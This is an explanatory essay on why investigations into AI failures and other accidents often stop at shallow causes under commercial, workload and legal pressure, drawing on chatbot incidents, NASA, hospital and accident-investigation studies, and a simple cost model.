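# How commercial pressure shapes investigations into AI failures

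## What an investigation has to find out, and where business pressure enters

An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or worked clearly worse than its maker intended. Examples include a driverless car that hits a pedestrian and a chatbot that quotes a price nobody offers. Official definitions tend to be narrower. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. That definition covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A model that only gets worse at its job for a month may fall outside it, though its maker still has to work out what happened.

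When an AI product fails, the company that runs it has two jobs. It has to restore acceptable performance (recovery), and it has to find out why the product failed and why nobody prevented the failure or caught it sooner (diagnosis). Often the same engineers do both, for an employer that loses money while the product is down. This raises the suspicion that investigators stop once the product works, before they reach causes in how the company trained the model, what its managers decided or what the business rewarded. The suspicion is plausible but hard to test, because an investigation can also stay shallow when investigators lack evidence, access or time.

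### From complaint to closed report

Software companies handle incidents in much the same way. The Pragmatic Engineer, an industry newsletter, collected accounts from more than 50 teams for *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*, and most of them follow the same sequence of steps.

An investigation starts with detecting the failure. In an ordinary outage, an automatic monitor usually raises the alarm. But a language model can fail by returning a fluent wrong answer with no error message, and then a person has to report the problem. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services.

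The next step is mitigation, which means stopping or limiting the harm, whether or not anyone understands the cause. With a chatbot, the quickest way is often to edit the system prompt, where the developer sets out the chatbot's role and rules and which the software adds to every conversation. Another option is a rollback, which replaces the faulty version with an earlier one.

Diagnosis may begin during mitigation or wait until the responders have rested. Investigators look for root causes, which are causes whose removal would prevent this failure and others like it. Most serious failures have several root causes. Investigators also look for contributing factors, which made the failure more likely or worse but would not have caused it on their own. How much they can find out depends partly on the investigation's scope, meaning the questions, dates, systems and people they may examine.

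Investigators eventually examine which tests the product passed before launch and which were never run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying a grading rule to its output. An A/B test gives a new version to a small share of real users while the rest keep the old one, and compares how the two groups rate and use the product.

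The last step is the postmortem, a written account of the incident, its causes and the planned corrective actions. Google's engineers write one after any data loss or any incident in which the engineer on duty had to step in, for instance with a rollback. Senior colleagues then review the draft. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists "Was the root cause sufficiently deep?" as one of the questions they ask. The corrective actions, such as a new test or a new rule for launches, go on the team's work list, where they compete with its other tasks.

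### Why recovery comes first

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers in a major outage to make the system work as well as it can under the circumstances, and to ignore their instinct to look for the cause first. They might divert traffic, switch off subsystems, or even freeze the whole service if it is corrupting data. Novice pilots likewise learn to fly the aeroplane first and troubleshoot later.

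Restoring service first is usually right for users. A customer who gets wrong advice at noon isn't helped by an excellent explanation at six if the wrong advice continued all afternoon. McKennan, writing for IT support staff, says that restoring service quickly means treating symptoms, which risks a recurrence, while searching for the cause could prolong the incident. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, has separate names for the two jobs. In the ITIL wording that EasyVista's *Incident Management* reproduces, incident management restores service as quickly as possible, and problem management identifies causes.

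The Microsoft data illustrate this rule. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed, but engineers ended only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. They ended 15.2% with a rollback and 22.4% with improvised fixes. These figures cover how engineers stopped each incident, not what they repaired afterwards, so the gap is not evidence of neglect. OpenAI followed the same order in April 2025. It patched the system prompt of a model that flattered its users, began a rollback the next day and, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), continued working out the causes after that.

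Restoring a system quickly can make a failure harder to diagnose, because the restored system may no longer reproduce the fault. Google therefore tells engineers to preserve logs and other evidence while they stop the damage. For an AI product, that would mean keeping the faulty version, its prompt and the conversations in which it failed.

All of this concerns the order of recovery and investigation. People often also claim that recovery sets the limits of the later inquiry, so that whatever got the product working becomes the explanation of why it broke. Only this second claim is in dispute. Two teams can both restore service in two hours, after which one spends two months on diagnosis and the other writes up the fix as the cause and stops. John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy who now advises companies on incidents, thinks the industry leans towards the quick write-up.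 "We often confuse fixing things fast with learning," he told The Pragmatic Engineer, adding that teams write most incident reports to file them, not to learn from them.

### A refund rule that did not exist

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service chatbot on a language model rented from an AI company. The chatbot tells a customer that she can return opened headphones within 60 days, but the shop accepts only unopened goods, within 30 days. She complains. An engineer finds the conversation, adds the correct rule to the system prompt, asks the same question ten times, gets the right answer each time and closes the ticket. Recovery is complete after two hours, but how far diagnosis goes depends on how many times somebody asks why.

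| Question | Answer | What acting on it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the customer get a false rule? | The system prompt did not contain the real one. | One line of text and two hours, already spent. |
| Why did the chatbot make up a rule instead of admitting that it had none? | Nobody had connected it to the shop's policy pages or set it to pass unknown questions to staff. | Some weeks of engineering, and slower answers. |
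| Why did the builders leave out the hand-over to staff? | Managers judged the project by the share of chats that ended without a human. | A new target, more support staff and smaller savings from the chatbot. |
| Why did nobody see the problem before customers did? | No evaluation contained a refund question. | A few days to write one, then a short wait before every later change. |
| Why did the shop have no such evaluation? | The head of sales wanted the chatbot live before the holidays and launched it without a test. | A rule that lets somebody hold back a launch, and the sales lost whenever they use it. |

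All five answers are true. The new line in the prompt prevents only this error, and next week the chatbot may make up a warranty. So the missing line is not a root cause, even though adding it worked. The missing hand-over and the managers' target help explain why the chatbot made the error, while the absent test and the hurried launch explain why the shop did not catch it. Once the chatbot is working again, its performance gives the shop no reason to investigate why nobody caught the error.

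Fixing a deeper cause does not always take more work, either. Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a great start for an evaluation, so the shop's test would take less work than its new target. The launch rule takes little work, but it is hard to adopt because it takes a decision away from somebody, perhaps the person who has to approve the postmortem.

Asking why repeatedly is a teaching device, and Andrew Hatch of LinkedIn, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer, warns that it narrows an inquiry to one chain of causes and can miss other root causes. In this case, another chain leads to the AI company that trained the model. Going deeper isn't always better either, since a few more whys would lead to the shop's wish to make money, which is true but doesn't help the investigation. Every investigation needs a stop rule, an explicit or tacit test for when investigators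 have explained enough, and people disagree about what determines it.

Something close to the invented case happened in Canada in November 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's web page ruled out claims after travel. An employee later conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal did not learn why the chatbot had gone wrong, because Air Canada gave it no information about the nature of the system. A company facing damages that small could easily decide not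 to spend a few weeks of engineers' time finding the cause.

### Where the pressure comes in

Lost revenue is the most obvious business pressure, but it mainly affects recovery. It affects diagnosis when learning more would mean keeping the product offline or running the faulty version again to see it fail. According to Google, one reason engineers sometimes cannot reproduce a fault in a live system is that further downtime would be unacceptable.

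A rival's launch puts pressure on the choice of corrective actions, because a new test or approval step delays the next release. Anthropic argues that evaluations can save time: when a better model comes out, teams without them face weeks of testing, while competitors who have them upgrade in days. It acknowledges, though, that rigorous evaluation can seem like overhead that slows shipping.

Liability gives a company a reason not to know what went wrong, or at least not to write it down. A postmortem recording that the head of sales skipped the test would be useful to the lawyer of the next customer who sues. The company's own lawyers may therefore narrow the questions or try to bring the inquiry under legal privilege, which lets a party withhold from a court or an opponent certain communications with lawyers and work prepared for litigation. A company concerned about its reputation also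 has reason to prefer a short account in which engineers found an odd bug and fixed it. But saying nothing can damage trust too. In a later chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, Google describes an honest postmortem as a tool for restoring trust, and observes that people who wait too long for an explanation will imagine one.

Business pressure also affects staffing, because the engineers who understand the failed system best are often the ones building its next version. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, explains that Google's teams weigh corrective actions against work on new features. When incidents repeat, Google has teams ask whether the pace of new features is taking priority over reliability fixes, and whether people are "putting Band-Aids on a more serious problem".

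Commercial interest can also favour a thorough investigation. Outages whose causes are never found tend to recur, and Crume and colleagues count lost trust and revenue among the results. A company that expects to bear the losses from the next failure therefore has a business reason to find the underlying cause. The pressure to keep an inquiry shallow is probably strongest where that cause is expensive to remove and someone else, such as a customer or bystander, would bear most of the harm from a repeat.

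### Four signs of a narrowed investigation

Outsiders seldom see these pressures operate. They see what the company publishes, and there four signs suggest that recovery has set the limits of the inquiry:

1. The case closes when a service metric recovers.
2. The investigators name the causes that are cheap to fix.
3. The scope leaves out training, launch decisions or incentives.
4. The remedies do not match the stated cause.

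Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Closing a case on the basis of a metric may be bookkeeping, because under ITIL the incident record should close when service returns, while the search for causes continues in a separate problem record that outsiders never see. Some faults also disappear before anyone can study them. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 19.7% of the serious incidents ended when the service recovered on its own. A closed incident is weak evidence against a company unless the company made no further inquiry.

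Causes that are cheap to fix are often the true ones. Google advises engineers to look early at recent changes, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. A recent change is also usually easy to undo. Chen and colleagues traced 24.5% of serious incidents to configuration and 12.7% to errors by operators. Causes that are cheap to fix are also easier to prove. The shop's engineer added a line and the false rule disappeared, whereas testing a suspected cause in training could mean retraining a model. One symptom can have many causes, and Google admits that engineers can often find only probable ones in production systems. Investigators who can't settle the deeper cause can say so in the postmortem, which is much less suspicious than never raising it.

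A company's investigation may be wider in scope than its public account suggests. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classify publicly reported responses to AI incidents, separating the investigation of causes from containment and recovery. They warn that engineering fixes, retraining and internal governance decisions usually stay in documents that companies do not publish. Privacy and security are part of the reason. Google keeps anything that might identify a user out of even its internal postmortems, and Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The shop has another excuse for a narrow scope, since it cannot inspect the training of a model it rents.

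Engineering culture can also narrow an investigation's scope. Many software companies use blameless postmortems, whose writers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, so that people can report mistakes without fear. But a launch decision usually has an identifiable person behind it, and a team trying not to blame the head of sales may leave out the decision as well as the name. Such tact, unlike privacy, can explain why a postmortem omits a skipped test.

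The shop would show the mismatch if its postmortem blamed the missing evaluation but listed only the new prompt line as a remedy. Google criticizes its sample bad postmortem for a related flaw, that most of the corrective actions limit damage and hardly any prevent a repeat. But a company may also list only a stopgap because the lasting repair will take months. Limiting damage may even be the better choice when there are many causes. After faulty maintenance software at Google wiped the disks of an entire class of servers around the world, engineers spent several weeks adding checks. A similar incident happened three years later, but the earlier work kept it far smaller. A mismatch therefore proves little when the postmortem is published, but it is much stronger evidence if the prompt line is still the only remedy a year later.

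## Why investigations stop early: theories and a simple model

Much of the theory about why investigations stop early comes from studies of factories, newspapers and the space shuttle, done decades before anyone investigated chatbots. In most of these theories, people stop because they run out of time or sincerely believe they have finished, not because anyone decides to cut the inquiry short. Both reasons are alternatives to the commercial explanation.

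### Stopping at a familiar cause

*Event analysis and the problem of causality* (Rasmussen, 1991) argues that what people identify as the cause of an accident depends on a pragmatic stop rule. Investigators work backwards from the damage and keep going if an event looks strange to them. A familiar kind of failure feels like an explanation, and if they also know a cure for it, they have no practical reason to continue. Since the rule is tacit, they mistake the point where they chose to stop for the cause of the accident.

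The familiar cause is often a person. Inquiries typically name an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot or a train driver, as the root cause, and Rasmussen observes that great effort then goes into training and safety campaigns. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) cites an analysis of US aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006. Investigators attributed 96% of the accidents in large part to the flight crew, and in 81% they reported people as the only cause. Crews do make mistakes, but in an industry with so many safeguards, it seems unlikely that four in five accidents had no other cause worth reporting.

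Dekker and colleagues also give an example of how arbitrary the stopping point can be. Flight SQ006 tried to take off from a closed runway at Taipei, where a critical taxiway light had burnt out. They write that the explanation could stop there. But Taiwan is outside the United Nations, so the airport design rules of the UN's aviation body do not bind it, and the reasons for that go back to the Chinese civil war. Unlike the civil war, the burnt-out light has a known fix.

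In the invented case of the online shop whose chatbot made up a refund rule, the engineer stopped investigating at the missing line in the prompt. The engineer may have stopped there because adding a line is a familiar fix. This can happen without commercial pressure, although a business can influence which fixes its staff consider available. Their tools may also influence them. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about causes that are no longer complete for systems full of computers.

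### Causes that threaten somebody

Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, describes single-loop learning, in which people in an organization find and correct errors without questioning the goals and policies behind them. A thermostat set to 68 degrees similarly keeps the room at 68 whether or not that is a sensible temperature. In double-loop learning, people question the goals and policies too. The shop's engineer found and corrected an error but did not ask whether managers should judge a chatbot by the share of chats that end without a human, as double-loop learning would have required.

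Argyris thinks most organizations suppress double-loop learning, usually without noticing. In his account, people at work try to win and to stay in control, so they hide how other people's errors affect them, and whoever made the error doesn't learn of its effects. Groups avoid threatening subjects and eventually hide the avoidance too, for instance by keeping files "just in case" a superior asks. As the information that reaches the top gets worse, managers tighten their controls, and employees become even more guarded.

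One of his cases is a large newspaper whose top managers competed with each other. They insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve their problems. A year after they got both, some errors had disappeared, but the difficult ones were now hidden inside the new system. Similarly, a company that responds to shallow postmortems with a better template could end up with neater postmortems that still leave out the head of sales.

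According to Argyris, people correct errors when doing so threatens nobody much, or when it is threatening but leaving the error alone would be worse. A court or regulator could therefore get people to fix a cause they would otherwise hide by making silence dangerous.

### No time to ask why

Repenning and Sterman, two management researchers at MIT, conducted more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001), they start from the premise that a process's output depends on the hours people work and on the process's capability, which is the usable output per hour of work. Improvement work raises capability slowly, and wear and change erode it.

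When output falls short, managers press people to work more. Once people have no spare hours left, they take time from maintenance, training and the search for root causes. Output rises at once, because capability takes time to decay. Later output drops below where it started, and managers press harder. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. A manager at an electronics plant told them that quality problems might surface only after the line had made a pile of defective parts. By then production was so far behind that "we didn't have time to figure out why the problem happened".

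Managers in the trap rarely recognize it, because pressure appears to work. Suppose they need six more hours of work per person per week. Workers find two of those hours by cutting breaks and the other four by dropping improvement work. The managers see six hours of extra output and conclude that their pressure worked three times as well as it did. They also promote the people who rescue late projects. At the shop, the engineer who got the chatbot working in two hours would be a hero. Nobody would credit an engineer who had written the refund test before launch, because the incident would never have happened.

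Most of the organizations that Repenning and Sterman studied were in the trap, but a dozen or so case studies can't show how common it is elsewhere. The loop can also run the other way. A firm that removes the causes of its failures spends less time on emergencies and can use the time saved to remove more causes.

### When a warning becomes routine

All of this assumes that people recognize a failure when they see one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA engineers stopped recognizing failures. In January 1986, seals called O-rings failed in the joints of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets, and the shuttle and its seven astronauts were lost. NASA had found O-ring damage on earlier flights but had kept flying.

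Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When they found some, they analysed it, concluded that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and accepted the risk. That decision became the precedent for accepting slightly more damage next time. Some warnings were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with it. Others were weak. The worst damage up to that point came after three unusually cold nights in Florida, which nobody expected to see again. By mid-1985 erosion occurred on every flight, and the engineers took this as proof that they understood it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that NASA's repeated fixes seemed to work, because the shuttle kept returning. The shop's engineer, with ten right answers in a row, had similar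 evidence.

Production pressure came from politics. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a programme that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites, so its funding came to depend on keeping to the schedule. As long as the engineers had strong numbers showing that the boosters were safe, they could not interrupt the schedule for tests to find out why the joint behaved as it did. This is very close to the charge against AI companies, except that NASA had no shareholders. Vaughan found no managers deliberately trading safety for the schedule. They followed every launch rule, and the engineers who protested against the last launch had recommended the earlier ones. She calls the disaster a "mistake, not misconduct". In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, and put the schedule first only when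 the danger was ambiguous.

The official inquiry into *Challenger* also stopped early. The Presidential Commission devoted a chapter to schedule pressure, but blamed NASA's leaders and left out the budget decisions of Congress and the White House. Seventeen years later, foam fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*, after engineers had come to accept foam strikes as their predecessors had accepted O-ring damage. The *Columbia* investigators concluded that nobody had fixed the organizational causes of the first accident. Vaughan was on their staff and they drew on her research, so their agreement with her isn't independent confirmation. The Commission's scope was also only part of the problem, because NASA never gave its new safety office the authority that the Commission had asked for.

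### The decision as a calculation

A simple model can illustrate the commercial explanation, using invented figures that are not estimates for any company. A deeper inquiry and the repairs it leads to cost the firm C and lower the chance of a recurrence from p1 to p2. A recurrence costs the firm F and everybody else E. Digging deeper therefore saves the firm (p1 − p2)F on average, and a firm that cares only about money stops when C is larger than that. Society as a whole gains from the deeper inquiry whenever C is below (p1 − p2)(F + E).

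Suppose C = $400,000, p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.2, F = $1 million and E = $2 million. The inquiry saves the firm an expected 0.3 × $1 million, or $300,000, which is less than the inquiry costs, so the firm stops. The expected saving to society, including the firm, is 0.3 × $3 million, or $900,000. Stopping therefore spares the firm a net loss of $100,000 but deprives society of a net gain of $500,000.

| Case | Firm's loss from a recurrence | Firm's expected saving | Firm's cost | Decision |
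|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $1 million | $300,000 | $400,000 | Stop |
| The firm must pay half of the outsiders' losses | $2 million | $600,000 | $400,000 | Dig deeper |
| It must pay half, and the findings add $250,000 to claims over the first failure | $2 million | $600,000 | $650,000 | Stop |
| A recurrence also drives away customers worth $500,000 | $1.5 million | $450,000 | $400,000 | Dig deeper |
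| A regulator fines firms $150,000 for an inadequate report on causes | $1 million | $450,000, with the fine avoided | $400,000 | Dig deeper |
| The firm sells reliability and would lose major contracts | $4 million | $1.2 million | $400,000 | Dig deeper |

The firm continues the investigation if a recurrence would cost it more than about $1.33 million, so in this example liability for just over a sixth of the outsiders' losses is enough. The decision depends on what the firm expects to pay rather than what it legally owes. If victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the firm's expected saving from continuing rises to $360,000 and it still stops.

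Liability for the last failure instead discourages a deeper inquiry, as the third row shows, because it adds to the inquiry's cost. A reporting duty deepens the inquiry only if someone at the regulator can tell an adequate report from an inadequate one. Otherwise, the firm will submit an inadequate report to save the $400,000.

In the last row, commercial pressure makes the inquiry deeper, and can make it too deep. Suppose $3 million of that firm's $4 million loss is business that would move to equally good rivals. Society then loses only $3 million from a recurrence, so a deeper inquiry is worth at most $900,000 to society, but the firm would pay up to $1.2 million for it.

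The model's weak point is that nobody knows p1 and p2 before the inquiry. If a quick fix seems to have worked, managers may estimate p1 at 0.3 when it is 0.5. Even a firm that had to pay the entire $3 million would then expect further investigation to save only $300,000, so it would stop. Making the firm pay the full amount doesn't correct this kind of error, which the engineers Vaughan studied also made.

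### Objections to looking for root causes

Some safety researchers reject the idea that an investigation should arrive at a root cause. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and elsewhere, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems have so many defences that disaster requires several small failures at once. Each failure is necessary but not sufficient, so he calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". This is a good argument against naming a single cause, but a weak one against searching for several.

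Dekker and colleagues argue that investigators construct causes by choosing which events to include, and that there is no objective way to choose. Dekker and Pitzer (2015) call it a myth of the safety profession that root causes can be found and explain accidents. If they are right, nobody can accuse a company of stopping short of the true cause. But Dekker and colleagues don't consider all accounts equally good, and they want investigators to gather as much information and as many perspectives as they can. By that standard, a postmortem written only by the engineers who made the fix is still a poor one.

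Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, argues more practically that investigators should concentrate on the causes somebody can control, because every accident has infinitely many causes without which it would not have happened. An injured worker, for example, would not have been hurt if they had stayed at home. This seems right to most people who have to write recommendations, but it leaves open whose control counts. The shop's engineer controls the prompt and its head of sales controls the launch date, so if only engineers take part, the inquiry will probably find only engineering causes.

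Cook's second objection is that deeper inquiries can do harm. He argues that remedies adopted after accidents usually make a system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail. He also thinks an identical accident is already very unlikely, because the flaws hidden in a system keep changing. In the model, this would mean p1 is low and p2 is not much lower. With p1 at 0.2 and p2 at 0.15, the $400,000 inquiry would save all parties combined only $150,000, and the firm would be right to stop. How far this applies depends on what counts as a recurrence. *Columbia* was not a repeat of the O-ring failure, yet similar habits of judgement produced both accidents. With a chatbot, even an identical failure is likely, because the same software answers every customer and someone will ask the same question again.

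Evidence from quality management seems to count against both the objection that firms which depend on reliability already have every reason to learn and the cost model, in which a firm never passes up a profitable inquiry. Repenning and Sterman report that companies seriously committed to total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of defects, outperform their competitors. But they also cite a study in which fewer than 10% of the 1,000 largest US companies had well-developed programmes. If both findings are right, many firms were passing up improvements that would have paid for themselves.

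### Telling the explanations apart

All five theories can explain a single shallow postmortem, but they differ on what would change its depth. If the shop gave its engineers two weeks free of other work to investigate, Repenning and Sterman's theory predicts a deeper investigation, and it is the only one of the five in which workload alone makes the difference. It also predicts that investigations get shallower after a run of emergencies, even while output still looks healthy.

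If Argyris is right, investigators would use the free fortnight to add detail about the prompt and would say nothing about the head of sales. Only his theory predicts silence about causes that are cheap to fix and well known to the staff, as long as they embarrass somebody powerful. Rasmussen's stop rule doesn't depend on overwork or embarrassment. It implies that a lawyer, a software engineer and a statistician with the same evidence and plenty of time would stop at different causes, because each would stop at one that people in their profession know how to fix.

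Vaughan's theory predicts that a fault will get more scrutiny the first time it appears than the tenth, even if the tenth is worse, and that the people who accept it will believe what they write. Private messages in which engineers call the official explanation nonsense would be evidence against her theory and for Argyris's.

Only the cost model predicts that how deeply a company investigates a failure depends on who pays if it recurs. If two companies have the same failure, equally busy staff and equally embarrassed managers, the model predicts that the one that would pay for a recurrence will investigate more deeply than the one that can leave the loss to its customers.

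## What studies of investigators at work have found

Researchers have followed nurses through their shifts, counted the remedies that hospitals propose after serious accidents, and interviewed accident investigators and the lawyers who run inquiries into cyberattacks. They saw people stop investigating early and heard some of the reasons, but they weren't testing the five theories against each other, and none of them observed an AI company. Some of the studies come from public bodies, which helps in judging how much of the problem is commercial.

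### Fixing the problem and moving on

Many failures never reach an investigator, because the person who runs into one deals with it and carries on. Tucker and Edmondson's *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003) is based on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with twelve nurses. The researchers saw 194 failures. In 28 of them, somebody did a task wrongly or needlessly. The researchers call the other 166 "problems", and usually something the nurse needed was missing, late or broken.

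One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she walked to another unit and took some of its supply, including a few extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients had clean beds within minutes. The other unit now had less linen, and whoever was responsible for supplying linen did not learn that her unit had run out. At other hospitals, nurses often solved the same problem by having linen sent over in a taxi.

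Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving also deals with the cause. For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what it took to go on caring for the patient. The researchers counted the other 7% as second-order, a category that included even an attempt to draw attention to the problem. In one case, a nurse phoned the manager of another unit, where an inexperienced colleague had wrongly sent a specialized bed along with a patient. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

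Typical problems were technically simple, such as missing medicines or ordinary meals delivered to diabetic patients. The nurses were also hardworking. Nine of the ten whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, for 45 minutes on average. Tucker and Edmondson blame practices that hospitals regard as strengths. Nurses learn to take personal responsibility for whatever comes up, wards run without spare staff, and managers leave capable people to work on their own. When a problem starts in another department, nobody with the authority to pursue it is around. Of the nurses who gave interviews, 70% thought their manager expected them to cope alone, and most found it gratifying to work around an obstacle.

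This is close to what Repenning and Sterman saw in factories, where people with no spare time dropped the search for causes first. It also fits Argyris, since asking for help could look like incompetence. Hospitals staff their wards tightly because nurses are expensive, but it isn't clear that this saved them anything. Coping with these failures took 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which Tucker and Edmondson put at $256,000 a year for a hospital with 200 beds. One patient spent an extra night in intensive care because a medicine arrived late, and the hospital bore the cost because it received a fixed payment for that type of care. In the cost model, a firm looks for the cause of a loss it has to bear itself. These hospitals mostly didn't, perhaps because nurses worked through lunch, which hid much of the loss from their managers. The $256,000 covers only the cost of coping with the failures,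 and Tucker and Edmondson do not work out what removing the causes would cost.

The researchers chose eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for nursing, so ordinary hospitals may well do worse. Observation time was uneven, with a third of the hours at one hospital and only 90 minutes at another. A nurse could also have raised a problem at a meeting the following week, when no researcher was there.

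### Formal inquiries with weak remedies

Hospitals investigate their worst failures more formally, usually through root cause analysis, a set of techniques that includes interviews, timelines and repeatedly asking why. The body that accredits most American hospitals has long required it after deaths and severe injuries.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined what root cause analyses led to at one large academic hospital. According to ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organization, the hospital carried out 302 analyses between 2001 and 2008, of which only 106 proposed remedies, 731 in total. The most common were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reminding staff of an existing policy (15.2%). ECRI describes these as the remedies least likely to prevent a repeat. The hospital repeatedly analysed cases in which surgical teams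 had left an object inside a patient, and such cases kept occurring.

The figures are old and come from one hospital. "Process change" is a broad label that probably covers some good remedies. A busy hospital will have some repeat accidents whatever it does, so the repeats alone do not show that the remedies failed. Still, it is hard to defend a hospital that has analysed the same accident several times and responds with another training session.

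*Our first review*, a review of root cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals, similarly found that most recommendations were weak. When investigators traced an incident to staff behaviour, they generally recommended discussing it at a meeting or sending people on a one-off course. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic. The investigators named unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist as one of the root causes, but did not explain what had been unclear. They recommended telling staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting, which the hospitals do after incidents anyway. The remedy did not match the stated cause, which is the fourth sign of a narrowed investigation.

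Hong Kong's public hospitals have budgets, busy staff and senior people to protect, and these seem to be enough to produce weak remedies even without shareholders or a product to put back on sale. A weak remedy in an AI company's postmortem is therefore poor evidence of commercial pressure, unless it is weaker than a public hospital would have produced.

Root cause analysis may itself be partly to blame for shallow accounts, since an investigator with plenty of time and no pressure can follow every step and still produce one. Peerally (2016) criticizes the method on much the same grounds as Cook and Hatch, who object to naming a single root cause and to relying on repeated whys. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* (2025), a review of inquiries in community mental health services, describes the same complaint. More than 80% of the literature it covers treats root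 cause analysis as the dominant approach, but one study it cites reports that investigators in mental health rarely find a root cause, and argues that the method does not suit rare and complex events such as suicide.

Peerally and Dixon-Woods, in *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong*, think it is unclear whether root cause analysis makes patients safer. Even if it doesn't, that wouldn't show that a company loses little by skipping it, because hospitals have mostly followed careful analysis with weak remedies.

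### What accident investigators can recommend

The manual investigators use can narrow an inquiry before the accident happens. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight manuals for accident investigators. Any such manual rests on a model of how accidents happen, so investigators whose manual covers equipment, procedures and training will report on those. A software company's postmortem template can have the same effect if it has a field for the change that triggered the failure but none for the decision to launch. However, the study covers only the manuals, and investigators may depart from them.

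The same three researchers then interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden for *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2010). Many investigations stopped at what the researchers call "preventable causes", the level at which somebody could find a remedy that was practical at the time. The choice of remedy therefore partly determines which causes the investigation reaches, whereas ideally the investigator would find the causes first and the organization would then fix them. This pattern, reported by working investigators, is very close to the stop rule that Rasmussen had described from theory.

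Most of the obstacles that the investigators described were conditions like those behind organizational accidents, not errors of reasoning. Lundberg and his colleagues also point out that if investigators leave out causes that nobody can fix at the moment, anyone who later combines their reports gets a distorted picture of why accidents happen.

Hopkins recommends something close to stopping at a practical remedy. According to Hutchinson's summary, the researchers warn against believing that investigations are rational, but not against believing that they are sensible.

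The commercial explanation depends on why a remedy is considered impractical. Sometimes the reason is physical or legal. But if management has already ruled out spending money or delaying a launch, investigators who consider only practical remedies will stay within those limits without being told to, and may never notice a conflict. The 22 interviews can't show how often this happens. To find out, a researcher would have to ask investigators which remedies they had considered and dropped, and why.

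A simpler explanation is that investigators are short of staff. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* reports a questionnaire answered by 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services, who considered the staff available for investigations rather scarce. They also made too little use of earlier risk analyses and audits, the documents most likely to show whether anyone had foreseen the problem. The investigators were rating their own resources, and people tend to say they have too few. Even so, a staff shortage is a plausible reason for an inquiry to stop at the first workable remedy, in a public agency as much as in a company.

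Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson later explored this problem with incident investigators at a Swedish air traffic services provider. In a series of workshops, the investigators looked for "blind spots" in their own practice, meaning features of the organization that hindered their inquiries. The workshops led to a method, with a set of discussion cards, for other organizations to use. The method doesn't measure how common each obstacle is, but it is based on the idea that a shallow investigation is a failure that should itself be investigated.

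### When lawyers direct the inquiry

In cybersecurity, people have told researchers that they narrow investigations to protect a company. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, the specialists who work out how an attacker got in. After a cyberattack, an American company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer then hires and directs the forensic firm, partly to bring the firm's findings under legal privilege.

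In the United States, attorney-client privilege extends to outside experts whose help a lawyer needs to give legal advice, and work-product protection covers documents people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule covers the underlying facts, so customers who sue after a breach can usually obtain the server logs. But if the protection holds, they can't obtain the expert's report on what went wrong.

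Legal privilege did not protect the report on Capital One's 2019 data breach. In March of that year an attacker got into the bank's systems and took personal data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank discovered the breach in July and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. Debevoise brought in Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate under its direction. Mandiant's report explained how the attack happened, where the bank's defences failed and what the bank should do next. Customers suing the bank demanded a copy.

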